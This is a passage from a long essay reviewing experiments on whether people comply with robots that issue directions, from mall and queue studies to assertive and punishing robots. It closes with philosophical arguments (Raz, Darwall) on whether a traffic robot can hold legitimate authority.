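The way a robot approaches someone may also matter. For *Stop Doing it! Approaching Strategy for a Robot to Admonish Pedestrians* (2019), researchers recorded an experienced security guard approaching 12 people who played pedestrians. Each pretended twice to be smoking where it was banned and twice to be lost, in random order. Mizumaru (2023) reports in *Study on Design of Robot-Induced Social Interactions* that the guard walked at about 1.3 metres per second towards smokers and 1.1 towards people who seemed lost. In 17 of his 24 approaches to smokers, he also turned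 sharply near the end and cut in front of the person, which he never did when someone seemed lost. He was not aware of any difference between his approaches.

The researchers programmed a robot with both the guard-like and the friendly style and tested them over ten weekday afternoons in a mall that bans using a phone while walking. The robot told people who were doing this that it was dangerous and asked them to stop. Eight of 13 people stopped for the guard-like robot, and 2 of 11 stopped for the friendly one (p = 0.047). People who glanced up at the robot and then went back to their phones counted as not stopping. If one fewer person had stopped for the guard-like robot, the difference would not have been significant at the usual 5% level.

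The guard-like approach may have worked partly by getting in people's way. In one trial, a walker changed course slightly to avoid the robot and stopped using the phone only after the robot cut into the new path. Mizumaru suggests that the robot probably seemed to be trying to block the way. All seven people interviewed after this approach said it had impressed or surprised them, but only three said it had convinced them of the danger. If the approach works mainly by surprising people, its effect may fade as they get used to such robots.

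Some of the failures were not clear refusals. One person said they hadn't understood what the robot said. Another kept using the phone because they saw no problem with it, but had stopped by the time a human interviewer walked up. Guards at the mall estimated that 80% of people obeyed them. If their estimate is right, the robot did worse than the guards even with the better approach, although a sample of 13 is too small to be sure.

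### Following too readily

People can also follow a robot when they have good reason not to. In an experiment by Robinette, Li and colleagues, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), a robot guided each of 26 participants to a meeting room, and did it badly for half of them. According to Schneier on Security's *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016), once the participant was in the room with the door closed, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participant opened the door, the robot, now lit with red lights, was pointing to an exit at the back of the building instead of the doorway the participant had come in through, which was marked with exit signs.

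All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had watched it fail a few minutes earlier. The researchers had expected people to stop following a robot that had performed poorly. Based on these 26 trials, the 95% interval for the share of people who would refuse is zero to about 13%.

It is less clear why they followed. In *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot*, Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues note that only a third of the participants noticed the doorway they had come in by. Many of the others may have thought the robot was showing them the only way out, so following it would not mean they trusted it over an exit sign. In *More Than Trust*, Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) add that the experimenters asked participants whether their choice meant that they trusted the robot, which may have suggested the answer. However, later trials make it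 hard to explain every case by inattention. According to Washburn and colleagues, participants stopped trusting the robot only if it had never worked at all or if it pointed into a dark room with a couch blocking the way.

Washburn and colleagues suspected that volunteering was part of the explanation, because people who have agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one. They cite a 1966 experiment in which researchers asked housewives to let five or six men into their homes for two hours to classify household products. Women who had first answered a short telephone survey were twice as likely to agree. Unlike a rider at a junction, someone who has signed up for a robot experiment has already agreed to one request.

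In April and May 2022, Washburn and colleagues tested how far volunteers would go by asking students in a Nevada university library to follow a delivery robot to three stops. On one route, the last stop was an emergency exit. Nobody opened the door, even when the robot waited in front of it for a minute. The robot had only beeped, however, and participants weren't sure what they were supposed to do. One left the package on the ground, saying that "an Amazon delivery driver wouldn't open someone's door". In a separate test with another door, the request to open it was clear to participants only when the robot spoke it aloud. The library study therefore shows that people don't readily guess at a risky request, but it doesn't show that they would refuse one they understood.

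The students' behaviour at an earlier stop fits this reading. The robot halted outside a common room that might have been private. When the package had no label, 9 of 11 lone students left it on the corridor floor, while both groups of friends took it inside. When it had a label, 3 of 4 lone students went in. The numbers are tiny, but people seem more willing to comply when they can tell what the robot is trying to do.

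Washburn and colleagues counted 26 valid trials and left out ten in which students followed the robot to every stop but delivered nothing. If those ten counted as non-compliance, students would have failed to comply in 28% of trials (10 of 36).

Other robots have persuaded people to do unwise things. Washburn and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Salem and colleagues in which a home robot made odd requests, and 27 of 40 participants poured orange juice on a plant when it asked. Participants complied about as often when the robot had been malfunctioning, and none said they did so because of its authority. In a 2017 study by Booth and colleagues, a robot asked students to let it into their dormitory. Most students who were alone refused, but when the robot carried a box of cookies, they were as likely as groups to let it in. Many who let it in recognised afterwards that it was a security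 risk.

A robot that defers can't count on people like these to catch its mistakes.

### The robot's body and the request

Experiments on obedience have used robots to keep volunteers at tedious tasks, supervise exams and punish poor performance. Edirisinghe and colleagues conclude from this work that robots can influence behaviour but are clearly less effective than humans in these roles. For example, people feel less guilty about cheating in front of a robot than a person. Making the robot more forceful doesn't reliably help, since participants in one experiment liked a punishing robot less and felt less safe around it.

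People seem more likely to follow a robot's directions when it is physically present. Mizumaru cites research by Bainbridge and colleagues in which more people complied with requests from a robot in the same place than from a remote one. A robot's shape has less consistent effects. Weerawardhana and colleagues showed 46 people videos of two robots making the same requests and asked whether they would comply. One was TIAGo, which has a humanlike upper body, and the other was a Turtlebot, a small box on wheels.

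| Request | Would comply with TIAGo | Would comply with Turtlebot |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the robot to the assembly point in a fire | 93% | 79% |
| Unplug another robot's internet cable | 66% | 88% |
| Hand over a driver's licence or other ID | 25% | 38% |

Some participants thought TIAGo's broad shoulders made it look like a policeman or a guide, which suited an emergency. For the other requests, more people said they would comply with the small robot, which some found cute and unthreatening. The request affected stated compliance much more than the robot's body did. Switching robots changed it by 13 to 22 percentage points, while switching from a fire evacuation to an ID check cut it by 68 points for TIAGo. Participants were responding to videos, and people may act differently when a robot is in front of them.

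In a second study, Weerawardhana and colleagues asked 50 people online to rank six ways of backing up an instruction by how convincing they were. In the fire scenario, the most common first choice was repeating the instruction, with 12 votes, followed by pointing to the evacuation notice, with 11. For the ID check, 15 people ranked background information first, which was that the robot was choosing people at random. People may want little explanation when the reason for a direction is obvious and the danger is close, and more when a robot asks for something that could be misused.

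People tend to comply more with taller people, so making a robot taller might be an easy way to give it more authority. Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Matter of Height* with a robotic service table that was either 95 or 132 centimetres tall. They told 44 students that an experiment was over and left each of them sitting in a room. The table then rolled in carrying a tablet with an invitation to answer a 300-question survey.

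The table's height made no significant difference to whether students accepted the invitation. Seventeen of 22 picked up the tablet from the short table and 15 of 22 from the tall one (p = 0.5). Those figures are the closest equivalent to a compliance rate. The paper's claim that students complied more with the short robot depends instead on the number of questions answered, which averaged 132.9 with the short table and 80.6 with the tall one. That difference was borderline significant (p = 0.05) after adjusting for the students' own height and age.

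The tall table also made students slightly more uncomfortable, scoring 2.74 on a nine-point scale against 1.87 for the short one, but it didn't seem more competent to them. Discomfort is not the same as perceived aggression, and the one remark about aggression that Faber and colleagues quote was about the short table. Students said they had helped because they wanted to be useful or were curious, and none mentioned the robot's characteristics. The experiment doesn't support the idea that people are more likely to obey a taller robot, though a table in a laboratory is very different from a 1.88-metre traffic robot in a police cap.

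### Why the rates differ so much

The table below gives compliance rates from studies in which a robot made a request in person, with exact 95% intervals except for the first mall study, where the count is approximate.

| Study | Request | Complied | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edirisinghe and colleagues | Move up or line up properly | 52 of 54 | 87–99.5% |
| Schneider and colleagues, first round | Stop using a phone while walking | About half of 160 | 42–58% |
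| Mizumaru, guard-like approach | Stop using a phone while walking | 8 of 13 | 32–86% |
| Mizumaru, friendly approach | Stop using a phone while walking | 2 of 11 | 2–52% |
| Robinette and colleagues | Leave by an unfamiliar exit | 26 of 26 | 87–100% |
| Faber and colleagues | Take up a long survey | 32 of 44 | 57–85% |

People complied most when a direction helped them do what they already wanted to do. Families in the queue wanted to reach the train, and participants in the smoke wanted to get out. The phone users wanted to keep using their phones, and the robot offered them nothing in return. Edirisinghe and colleagues similarly argue that telling people to move in a queue provokes little reactance, the urge to resist a perceived threat to one's freedom, because few people care much about being free to stand in the wrong place.

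It also matters whether people already know they are breaking a rule. Most of the visitors the queue robot admonished had made an honest mistake, so the robot told them something new. Phone users are more likely to know what they are doing, so a reminder adds little except pressure. One visitor in the queue predicted that people who misbehave on purpose would probably dismiss the robot as nagging.

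A person in a queue also has to stay near the robot, often for several minutes and in front of other families, whereas a walker who ignores it is out of earshot within seconds. This difference also affects how compliance was measured. The queue trial counted people as compliant if they moved after any of three requests, while Mizumaru judged walkers on what they did immediately after one. If the walkers had been unable to leave, more of them might have complied at the second or third request, or they might have become annoyed and refused more firmly.

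### From the trials to the street

Recent fieldwork has done little to show whether the results of these trials would hold at a road junction. Blair and colleagues observed in 2025 that real-world studies of social robots still mostly take place in controlled environments with participants chosen beforehand. No field study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report a compliance rate for a robot directing strangers in the street.

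The closest figures are for how often people help a robot. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) recorded 29 passers-by helping a robot that was unsure what to do, over 15.5 hours on paths around a university. At one site, about 7.3 people passed per minute and 14 helped in 6.5 hours, roughly one in 200. At a busier site, with 28.2 people per minute, 10 helped in 5.5 hours, about one in 930. Most of the others hadn't refused anything, and many may not have noticed that the robot needed help. But the figures suggest that a robot will get very little response from a crowd if it doesn't single anyone out. Few pedestrians even looked down at the delivery robots in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, which were about knee-high, and the robots often came close to collisions.

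A full-sized traffic robot that calls out to one rider should at least get that rider's attention. Whether the rider then complies will partly depend on novelty, which could raise or lower compliance. Several visitors in the queue laughed in amazement when the robot admonished them, and then did as it asked. A commuter who passes the same robot every morning will not be amazed, and may have learned what happens to people who ignore it. None of these experiments followed the same people for long enough to show how compliance changes as the novelty wears off.

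Culture may also affect compliance. Edirisinghe and colleagues note that security guards in Japan are unarmed, friendly and used to helping customers, so people may have treated the robot as they would treat a guard. They expect people in countries with a different kind of guard to ignore the robot more easily. The mall studies also took place in Japan, though, so a cooperative culture doesn't guarantee high compliance.

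The queue robot also had human support. Five members of the research team stood three or four metres from the queue, and event staff were close enough to step in. Some visitors said they would comply because of the operator or other people nearby. A rider may feel freer to ignore a robot that works alone, like the one in Longgang.

The stakes were small in almost all of these trials. Moving up in a queue takes a few seconds, and nobody faced a penalty for staying put. A rider who is late for work has more to lose by waiting behind the line, but ignoring the robot could lead to a police record. Because of that risk, the mall results may underestimate compliance at a junction. Riders resemble the phone users in most other ways. They are on the move, usually know the rule and can leave at any time.

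The range of plausible rates of non-compliance is therefore very wide. If each of the Hangzhou squad's 230,000 warnings had gone to a different person, about 8,500 people would not have complied at the queue trial's rate, and about 115,000 at the first mall study's rate. Officers could perhaps look into most of 8,500 cases individually, but not most of 115,000.

Police could narrow this range by publishing how many riders comply after each of the three reminders. They would also need to know how many riders correct themselves without a reminder, as five of the visitors in the queue did just before the robot spoke. To measure this, they could have the robot stay silent for a random selection of the minor violations it detects and count how many riders move back on their own.

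## What happens when a robot insists

After a refusal, a robot can insist by dropping the "please", repeating itself, announcing a penalty or moving closer. More people may then comply, but they may also think the robot behaved badly. Most experiments on this compare ways of making a first request, so they are weaker evidence about people who have already refused.

In negotiation research, assertiveness means pursuing one's own goals confidently and cooperatively, without threats. A robot is being assertive when it says what it needs and why. A command, such as "Step aside!", is blunter and less courteous, while a threat announces a penalty for refusing. A strategy is effective if the person complies, and acceptable if the person thinks the robot acted properly. A strategy can have only one of these qualities, since people may move for a robot they resent or ignore one they approve of.

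The main reason to expect pressure to backfire is reactance. People who feel it may get angry, turn against the robot's directions, or deliberately do the opposite.

### Fifteen ways to ask someone to move

*Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots* (Babel, Kraus and Baumann, 2021) compared fifteen strategies in each of two online experiments. In the first, 61 people, mostly students, imagined putting luggage into a station locker while standing in a cleaning robot's way. In the second, 93 people imagined getting food ready in their kitchen 15 minutes before a party, while a robot needed to vacuum. Each person read about five of the strategies and said whether they would move at once, move, finish their task first or stay put.

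The gentler strategies included asking politely, apologising, thanking the person and explaining that the robot had to clean. The harsher ones included giving the command "Get out of the way!" three times in a row and driving forward until the robot touched the luggage. At the station, the robot threatened to call security, and in the kitchen it threatened to go on strike.

Babel and colleagues found that the harsh strategies were both less acceptable and less effective than the polite ones. They had expected the harsh ones to be less acceptable but more effective. At the station, about 86% of people said they would move for a robot that apologised, thanked them or promised to praise them in front of others. Only about 41% said they would move for one that drew attention to them by getting louder, and the other harsh strategies had similar results. Compliance was lower in the kitchen, at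 46% for a typical polite strategy and about 26% for the harsh ones.

The table below shows how much the type of strategy (harsh, neutral or polite) mattered for each outcome. The figures are partial eta squared, the share of the variation in answers that the type of strategy accounts for after excluding variation from other known sources. By convention, anything above 0.14 is a large effect.

| Outcome | Station | Kitchen |
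|---|---|---|
| Intention to comply | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Acceptance | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Trust | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| Fear | 0.59 | 0.28 |

At the station, harshness lowered people's opinion of the robot far more than it lowered their willingness to move. The threat, the repeated shouting and the contact with the luggage frightened people most. In the kitchen, people trusted the threatening robot least, even though it only threatened to stop work. About a third of them refused to comply with the command or the threat, and nine people wrote that they would switch off a robot that used harsh strategies.

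The robot's perceived power had opposite effects in the two settings. When a robot at the station used a harsh strategy, each extra point of perceived power on a five-point scale quadrupled the odds that a person would give a more compliant answer. In the kitchen, an extra point cut those odds by about three-quarters, even when the robot was polite. Acceptance and compliance rose together in the kitchen but were unrelated at the station. Babel and colleagues suggest that people in public may feel watched and in a weaker position, and so give way to a robot whose behaviour they reject. A traffic robot in a police cap could also make people comply while resenting it, which its compliance rate would not show.

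Small differences in wording also mattered. "Please clear the way. Thanks a lot!" worked well at the station, but "Thank you for leaving the kitchen" did as badly as the harsh strategies, probably because it took the person's agreement for granted. The Hangzhou robot risked giving the same impression when it thanked a rider for his cooperation while asking him to move back.

Babel and colleagues recommend that a robot combine politeness with a reason or a benefit, and become more assertive only if that fails. They add that a robot in a crowded place should first check that the person has room to move. They did not test this sequence. Only about 20 people rated each strategy at the station, so the percentages for single strategies are rough.

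### Expecting an assertive robot

People's prior beliefs about a robot may matter as much as what it says. In the lift study, Babel and colleagues told some of the 335 participants that the delivery robot was programmed to be dominant and would not always give way to humans. They told the others that it was submissive and would give way. The robot then either asked "Would you please let me go first?" or commanded "Let me go first!", both times adding that the food would get cold. Participants who let it go first had to wait 30 seconds.

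| What people expected, and what the robot did | Would let it go first after a polite request | Would let it go first after a command |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant robot that went first | 83% | 65% |
| Submissive robot that waited | 68% | 50% |
| Submissive robot that went first | 62% | 56% |

Participants made this choice before seeing what the robot did next, but they had already seen it behave the same way in an earlier round without a request. Only 34 to 48% were willing to let it go first in that round, so the request made people more willing to yield.

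Babel and colleagues conclude that politeness made the robot more acceptable but not more effective, because none of the three differences between request and command was statistically significant. However, all three favored the request, and pooling them gives compliance of about 71% for the polite request and 57% for the command, a gap unlikely to be due to chance (p is roughly 0.02 or lower). Politeness probably did help, but each group had fewer than 60 people, which was too few to show the effect on its own.

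The effect of expectations is less certain than it looks from the 83% figure, which is significantly higher than 62% but not significantly higher than 68%. Some participants may also have let the dominant robot through out of resignation rather than respect, because they thought it would go first whatever they chose.

Expectations also affected how people felt about being asked. A polite request raised acceptance and lowered reactance among people who expected a dominant robot, compared with the round in which it said nothing. But even a polite request raised reactance among people who expected a submissive robot and saw it wait.

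Overruling people seems to provoke them more than blunt wording does. Some participants wanted to go first and expected the robot to wait, but saw it enter first. After a polite request, their reactance scores averaged 5.6, compared with 2.4 for participants who had been willing to let it through. After a command, the averages were 5.5 and 3.1. People who refuse robots may be more easily annoyed to begin with, but the gap is large, and politeness did not reduce the reactance of those the robot overruled.

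People who meet the same robot repeatedly may respond best to a request that sounds small. In another online study, 103 people dealt with a household robot six times over two sessions. The robot made an appeal, gave a command or made its request sound small, and it thanked some participants when they complied. Making the request sound small and then thanking people worked best. It was also the only approach for which people said they would comply with the robot about as often as with a household member. Commuters who pass the same traffic robot every day might respond similarly, though they don't live with it.

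### Telling reactance from other non-compliance

Boos, Herzog and colleagues, in *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), separate reactance from missed and misunderstood directions by dividing the response into three steps. The person perceives the robot's signal, understands it, and then decides what to do. The share of people who knowingly comply is therefore

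P(perceive) × P(understand, if perceived) × P(comply, if perceived and understood)

In two experiments, a robot tried to go first through a narrow passage. In one, 97% of people perceived the robot's signal, and all of those understood it. In the other, 24% would give way when the robot's task was as urgent as their own, and 73% when it was slightly more urgent. Multiplying these figures gives overall compliance of about 23% and 71%, so a slightly more urgent task would triple compliance without any change to the signal.

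The framework treats reactance as both a behaviour and a feeling. As a behaviour, it means that people do what is needed less often when a robot tells them to than when it doesn't. By this test, the threat at the station did not cause reactance overall, because more people said they would move when the robot threatened them than when it waited in silence. The command got no more people to say they would move than waiting did. Babel and colleagues describe intentional refusals as reactance, but some of those people might have refused any request.

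The feeling of reactance consists of anger and negative thoughts, which researchers can measure only by asking people. People in the lift study reported more reactance after commands than after polite requests. These reports are better evidence that commands provoke people than a count of refusals would be.

On the street, the behavioural test requires comparing people the robot addressed with people it did not. Boos and colleagues propose assuming that half of the people who neither notice nor understand a signal will happen to do what was requested. That assumption is unreliable at a junction, where nearly all riders over the line may stay there until the light changes.

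The remedy also depends on which of the three steps fails. A second kind of signal or an explanation can help people who missed or misunderstood a direction. If people understand it but still don't comply, Boos and colleagues warn that the cause may be reactance and that a louder or more explicit signal is unlikely to help. The robot should then be friendlier, justify its request or show that its task is worthwhile.

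### Reproach, punishment and anger

Experiments with real robots show that pressure can fail in other ways too. In *Too good to be true* (2024), a small humanoid robot offered people free gifts. When people touched it or took cookies without permission, it told them to stop. Two of them quickly walked away, but most of the others felt neither threatened nor guilty. They found the reproach funny and touched the robot more, until the experimenters stepped in. Nobody behaved this way when a human made the offer.

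People might find it harder to laugh at a robot that can punish them. *Castigation by Robot* argues that robots in positions of authority must be able to punish, because such positions often require it. Jois and Wagner (2021) tested how people respond in *What Happens When Robots Punish?*. Forty people sorted coloured chips against the clock while wearing a robotic exoskeleton, a frame strapped to the arms. When they made a mistake or worked too slowly, a recorded voice told them that they were being punished and had to stop for ten seconds. In one of the two rounds, the exoskeleton also locked their arms. The robot administered the punishments by itself for half the participants, and a human experimenter triggered them with a button for the other half.

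Participants complied fully with their punishments in 30 of 40 rounds when the human gave them and 21 of 40 when the robot did (p = 0.036). Jois and Wagner suggest that people may not grant a robot the social authority to punish. But the test treats each person's two rounds as independent, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. Participants also made about two more mistakes per round with the robot, so they received more punishments and had more chances to disobey at least one.

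Locking people's arms did not significantly increase compliance compared with the voice alone. The sensors misread about one chip in 40, so some participants were punished for mistakes they had not made and had good reason to object. The experiment did not examine whether these participants were more likely to disobey.

A robot can also apply pressure by expressing anger, without imposing a penalty. In *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse*, Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda (2024) tested this with 23 Japanese children aged seven to nine. Each child spent four six-minute breaks in a room with a patrolling robot. An adult working with the researchers showed the child how to block the robot, encouraged them to try it and then withdrew to a corner.

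In one break, the robot kept asking the child to move. In the others, it acted angry in one of three ways. Furious anger was loud and fast, with swinging arms and lines such as "Get out of the way, now!" Quiet anger was low-pitched and withdrawn, and scolding anger was a lecture. The robot's programmed anger level rose by two points per second while a child blocked it and fell by half a point per second otherwise. If a child blocked it continuously, it reached mild anger (65 points) after about 33 seconds and strong anger (95 points) after about 48 seconds.

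Only furious anger significantly reduced how often children blocked the robot. They blocked the furious robot 2.91 times on average, compared with 4.65 times for the calm one. The total time they spent blocking it did not fall significantly, partly because a few children kept blocking it for a long time however it behaved. Nine children called the furious robot scary, and Nishiwaki and colleagues suspect that fear led children to block it less often. But 13 of the 23 children said that the robots' behaviour made them curious or amused. One child said, "It was scary, but I wanted to hear what the robot would say".

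The children blocked the robot because an adult had invited them to, so the result may not apply to children who start blocking a robot on their own. It is also unclear whether the effect would last once they learned that the robot's anger had no consequences. Nishiwaki and colleagues ask who would be responsible if an angry robot badly frightened a child, and suggest trying other strategies first. Anger is even harder to justify in a traffic robot, because frightening a cyclist beside moving cars could cause an accident.

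Giving a robot more authority does not reliably make people comply either. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) describes conflicting results. In one experiment, people were more likely to comply with a robot that seemed to have more authority than the experimenter, but in another, people complied more with a robot that did not act as an authority.

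### Should people learn to accept assertive robots?

If changing a robot's manner has only a limited effect, designers could try to change what people expect of robots. Babel and colleagues propose considering such a "mindset change". They argue that service robots increasingly do urgent work, such as delivering medicine, but most people expect robots to be submissive and put their own needs ahead of the robot's. In the lift study, politeness did not make up for behaviour that violated this expectation. The public may therefore need to learn to see robots as equals in some situations, or as stand-ins for the people they serve. This change might also reduce the bullying of robots.

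The strongest part of this argument is that the robot's task often matters to someone else. A person who holds up a robot carrying medicine makes a patient wait. If people saw the robot as acting for that patient, they might give way for the same reasons they make room for a nurse.

One objection is that routinely giving way to robots trains people to obey ones that may not deserve it. People have already followed a robot through a smoke-filled building even though it had just performed badly. If people learned to assume that an assertive robot has a good reason, they would give way to one with a faulty map or a false detection as readily as to one carrying medicine. A company could also benefit by programming its robots to claim urgency for ordinary deliveries.

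Suppose, as in the earlier made-up example, that 10% of directions are wrong and that people refuse 75% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. If a campaign to teach compliance halved both refusal rates, people would follow about 23 more correct directions and 38 more wrong ones out of every 1,000. The campaign would make people worse off if following a wrong direction does five times as much harm as following a correct one does good. If people had started by refusing half of the correct directions, they would follow 225 more correct ones, and the benefit would slightly outweigh the harm. Teaching people to comply is therefore most defensible where they refuse many correct directions and the robot's mistakes do little harm.

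Babel and colleagues raise some of these concerns. An assertive robot could take the lift from an older person who can't stand for long, and they suggest that people should perhaps always be able to refuse without fearing consequences such as shame. A campaign that presents refusing a robot as bad manners would make that condition hard to meet.

The lift experiment also supports the more modest proposal of telling people about a particular robot. Participants read two sentences about how one robot behaved and why, without being taught to see robots as equals. A city could similarly tell people what a robot is for, what it may ask and who is responsible for it. People could then judge when to follow that robot, and the city would not have to ask them to trust robots in general.

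### From online scenarios to the street

Nearly all of the evidence on commands, threats and expectations comes from people answering questions at a screen. In *Investigating the Validity of Online Robot Evaluations* (Babel, Asenbauer and colleagues, 2021), 29 people rated three robots, first online and then in a laboratory. The lift paper cites this as evidence that ratings of acceptance and politeness are comparable in the two settings, but participants may have repeated their online answers in the laboratory. *Virtual reality check* (Plomin, Schweidler and Oehme) notes that researchers have not thoroughly examined whether people experience robots in the same way on a screen, in virtual reality and in the physical world.

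Online studies are probably better at showing which robot behaviour people find acceptable than what makes them comply. People can tell from a description that a threat is rude, but they may not know how they would react to a heavy machine in front of them. In the Japanese mall, more phone users stopped for the confrontational robot than for the friendly one, and the furious robot reduced obstruction. Both samples were small, but the results are reason to doubt the online finding that harsh behaviour is less effective.

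The online scenarios also had the robot asking for something it needed for its own task, such as a clear floor or a place in the lift. A traffic robot asks people to move for the sake of other road users, which may make a firm tone more acceptable. But it may also be enforcing a rule that riders break on purpose, which none of these scenarios tested.

Finally, participants in an online study necessarily notice a robot's words because they read them on a screen, so the study estimates only the last of Boos and colleagues' three probabilities. Suppose 83% of people would comply with a polite robot once they had heard and understood it. If pedestrians listening to music heard the robot only as often as those in Taipei heard the anthem, about 34% of the time, no more than 28% of them would knowingly comply. Getting those listeners' attention would make much more difference than changing the robot's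 tone.

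## Whether a machine can have authority over people

A robot may get a rider to move by startling him or wearing a police cap, but that doesn't mean he would have been wrong to stay put. If the robot's direction gives him a duty to obey, he needs a good reason to refuse, and the robot has some justification for persisting. Otherwise the direction is only advice or a request, and he may decline unless another rule requires him to move.

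### Power, belief, expertise and authority

Having authority is different from having power. A mugger with a knife has power over people, but no right to their obedience. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, says that one person has power over another if they can get the other to do things they wouldn't otherwise do, whether by helping or harming them, changing their options, or influencing what they believe and want. The Hangzhou robot has this kind of power because it tells a rider that he is over the line, and its reports to the police mean he may be penalized for staying there.

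The power in Hangzhou belongs mainly to the police. Lazar argues that a system that applies pre-programmed rules may be only a tool, in which case the people who deployed it hold the power, but that the system may itself exercise power if its behaviour comes from its own learning and it works too fast and on too large a scale for them to control. In Hangzhou, the police can change the rule of three reminders, and a human decides what to do with each report. It would be less clear who held the power if a robot learned for itself how strongly to urge each passer-by to comply.

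People may also mistakenly believe that someone has authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) calls a state a de facto authority if it keeps public order and people generally obey it because many of them think it has the right to command. Robots can gain some of this acceptance. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* cites an experiment in which people complied more often with a robot security guard when they perceived it as more humanlike. In another, people working with a human and a robot were influenced more by whichever had authority. An actor in a police uniform might get the same response, so such results can't show that anyone has a duty to obey.

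A theoretical authority is an expert, such as a doctor, whose statements give people a reason to believe something. Similarly, if a robot's radar detects a motorbike behind a bus, its warning gives pedestrians a reason to believe that crossing is dangerous. A pedestrian who has just seen the motorbike stop can discount the warning without disobeying anyone.

A legitimate practical authority gives people a duty to act. Philosophers call its directives content-independent reasons, meaning that people should follow them because of who issued them, not because of what they require. If a legislature sets a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, drivers must keep to 55, even if 50 would have been equally sensible. A robot has this kind of authority only if its instruction to move back gives a rider a reason to do so, in addition to the red light and the danger.

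A city may be justified in posting robots even if nobody has a duty to obey them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a right to be obeyed from a mere permission to issue and enforce directives. Some philosophers argue that people can have a duty not to interfere with an authority without having a duty to obey it. On that view, tipping over a traffic robot could be wrong even if ignoring its directions was not.

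### Raz's argument from better decisions

In the abstract of Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that an authority is legitimate when it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Applied to a traffic robot, the argument runs as follows:

1. Someone has authority over you if you would act better on your own reasons by treating their directives as binding than by judging for yourself. Raz calls this the normal justification thesis.
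2. The directives should be based on reasons that already apply to you, such as your safety and that of other road users.
3. At some junctions, riders would act better on those reasons if they treated a robot's directions as binding.
4. The robot therefore has authority over those riders at those junctions.

People who treat a direction as binding let it replace some of their own reasons instead of weighing it against them. This account doesn't require the authority to have a mind, so a machine could in principle have authority over people.

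Accuracy alone would not be enough, because the robot also has to do better than the rider's own judgement. Suppose a share e of the robot's directions are wrong, and a rider who judges for himself refuses a share r of the correct directions and w of the wrong ones. Following a correct direction is worth 1, following a wrong one costs h, and refusing is worth 0. He does better by treating every direction as binding if

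(1 − e) × r > e × w × h

The left side is what he gains from correct directions he would have refused. The right side is the harm from wrong directions he would have avoided. With the earlier made-up figures of r = 5%, w = 75% and h = 5, the robot would have to be right about 98.7% of the time. A robot that was right 95% of the time, in line with SUPCON's claim for its violation recognition, would not be accurate enough. If the harm from a wrong direction only equaled the good from a correct one, the robot would need to be right about 94% of the time.

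The result also depends on the rider. If a less careful rider refused half of the correct directions and 75% of the wrong ones, he would do better by always following the robot that was right 95% of the time, even if mistakes were five times as harmful. The robot would then have authority over him but not over the more careful rider. Raz accepts that authority varies from person to person in this way, and doubts that states have all the authority they claim. This is an awkward basis for a city's enforcement, because cameras can't show who has good judgement.

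#### Mistakes and unheard reasons

On Raz's account, a robot could keep its authority even if it sometimes made mistakes. If people had to check whether each direction was correct before following it, they would gain nothing by treating directions as binding. Critics object that it is irrational to ignore the facts of a particular case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz's main reply is that people should override a rule only in clear cases and otherwise follow it without reconsidering. A rider can therefore refuse if he sees that a robot is sending him into the path of a lorry, but he should comply if he only thinks that the stop line is a metre too far back.

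A robot that can't hear a rider's reasons for refusing has less authority than one that can. If his brakes have locked, a direction to reverse ignores the most important fact, so it can't replace his own judgement about the brakes. Authority often has limits of this kind. For example, a manager may be entitled to override an employee's view about which task is more efficient, but not a concern that a task is dangerous. Similarly, a robot may be able to settle where riders should wait without settling whether a particular rider can safely get there. Giving riders a way to answer would help the robot take more of their reasons into account, which would strengthen its claim to be obeyed.

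People must also be able to know that the authority has better judgement than they do. *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride, 2011) identifies this as a background condition of Raz's view. Riders in Hangzhou can't easily know this about the robots without an independent audit. Even a perfect robot would fail the condition if the public had no good evidence of its accuracy.

#### The expert who can't give orders

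The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that following someone's directives may be wise without being a duty. He imagines a financial expert whose instructions would help him save for retirement better than his own decisions. Ignoring her might be foolish, but she has no right to his obedience. If Darwall is right, a pedestrian who ignores an accurate robot may be reckless but has no duty to obey it.

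Raz agrees that the expert has no practical authority, but denies that she meets his condition. Once she has named the best fund and Darwall believes her, he knows as much as she does about which fund to choose. McBride calls this knowledge symmetry. Knowledge symmetry does not arise in the same way when an instruction settles an open question, such as which side of the road everyone should drive on, because there was no correct side to know before the instruction.

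This reply leaves robots with a fairly narrow kind of authority. A robot that says "a lorry is turning, stay back" is acting as an expert, because a pedestrian who believes it now knows about the lorry too. Most of the Hangzhou reminders add less, since riders can usually see the red light themselves. A robot has a better claim to authority when it settles where a queue ends, or which lane goes first after the signals fail. Raz considers the ability to coordinate people a major source of political authority, and a robot that everyone can see may coordinate a junction well even if its judgement is no better than a driver's.

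Still, the ability to improve people's decisions may not be enough to give a machine authority over them. In an example by Thomas Christiano, George opposes the Nazis but agrees to run their chemical weapons factory because he will be worse at it than anyone else. He can best act on his own reasons by following their directives, yet it seems perverse to say that they have authority over him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nathan Adams would add two conditions to Raz's account. An authority must be trustworthy enough, and it must recognise the responsibility that comes with changing what other people have reason to do. A robot with a good record might be trustworthy enough, but it is hard to see how today's traffic robots could recognise that responsibility.

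### Darwall's argument from accountability

Darwall's own theory of authority starts from what people can demand of one another. Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, imagines that someone is standing on your foot. You could show him that you are in pain, perhaps with just a grimace. He would then have the same reason to move that anyone would have to relieve your pain. Or you could demand that he get off. If he accepts your demand as valid, he also accepts that you may complain if he doesn't move.

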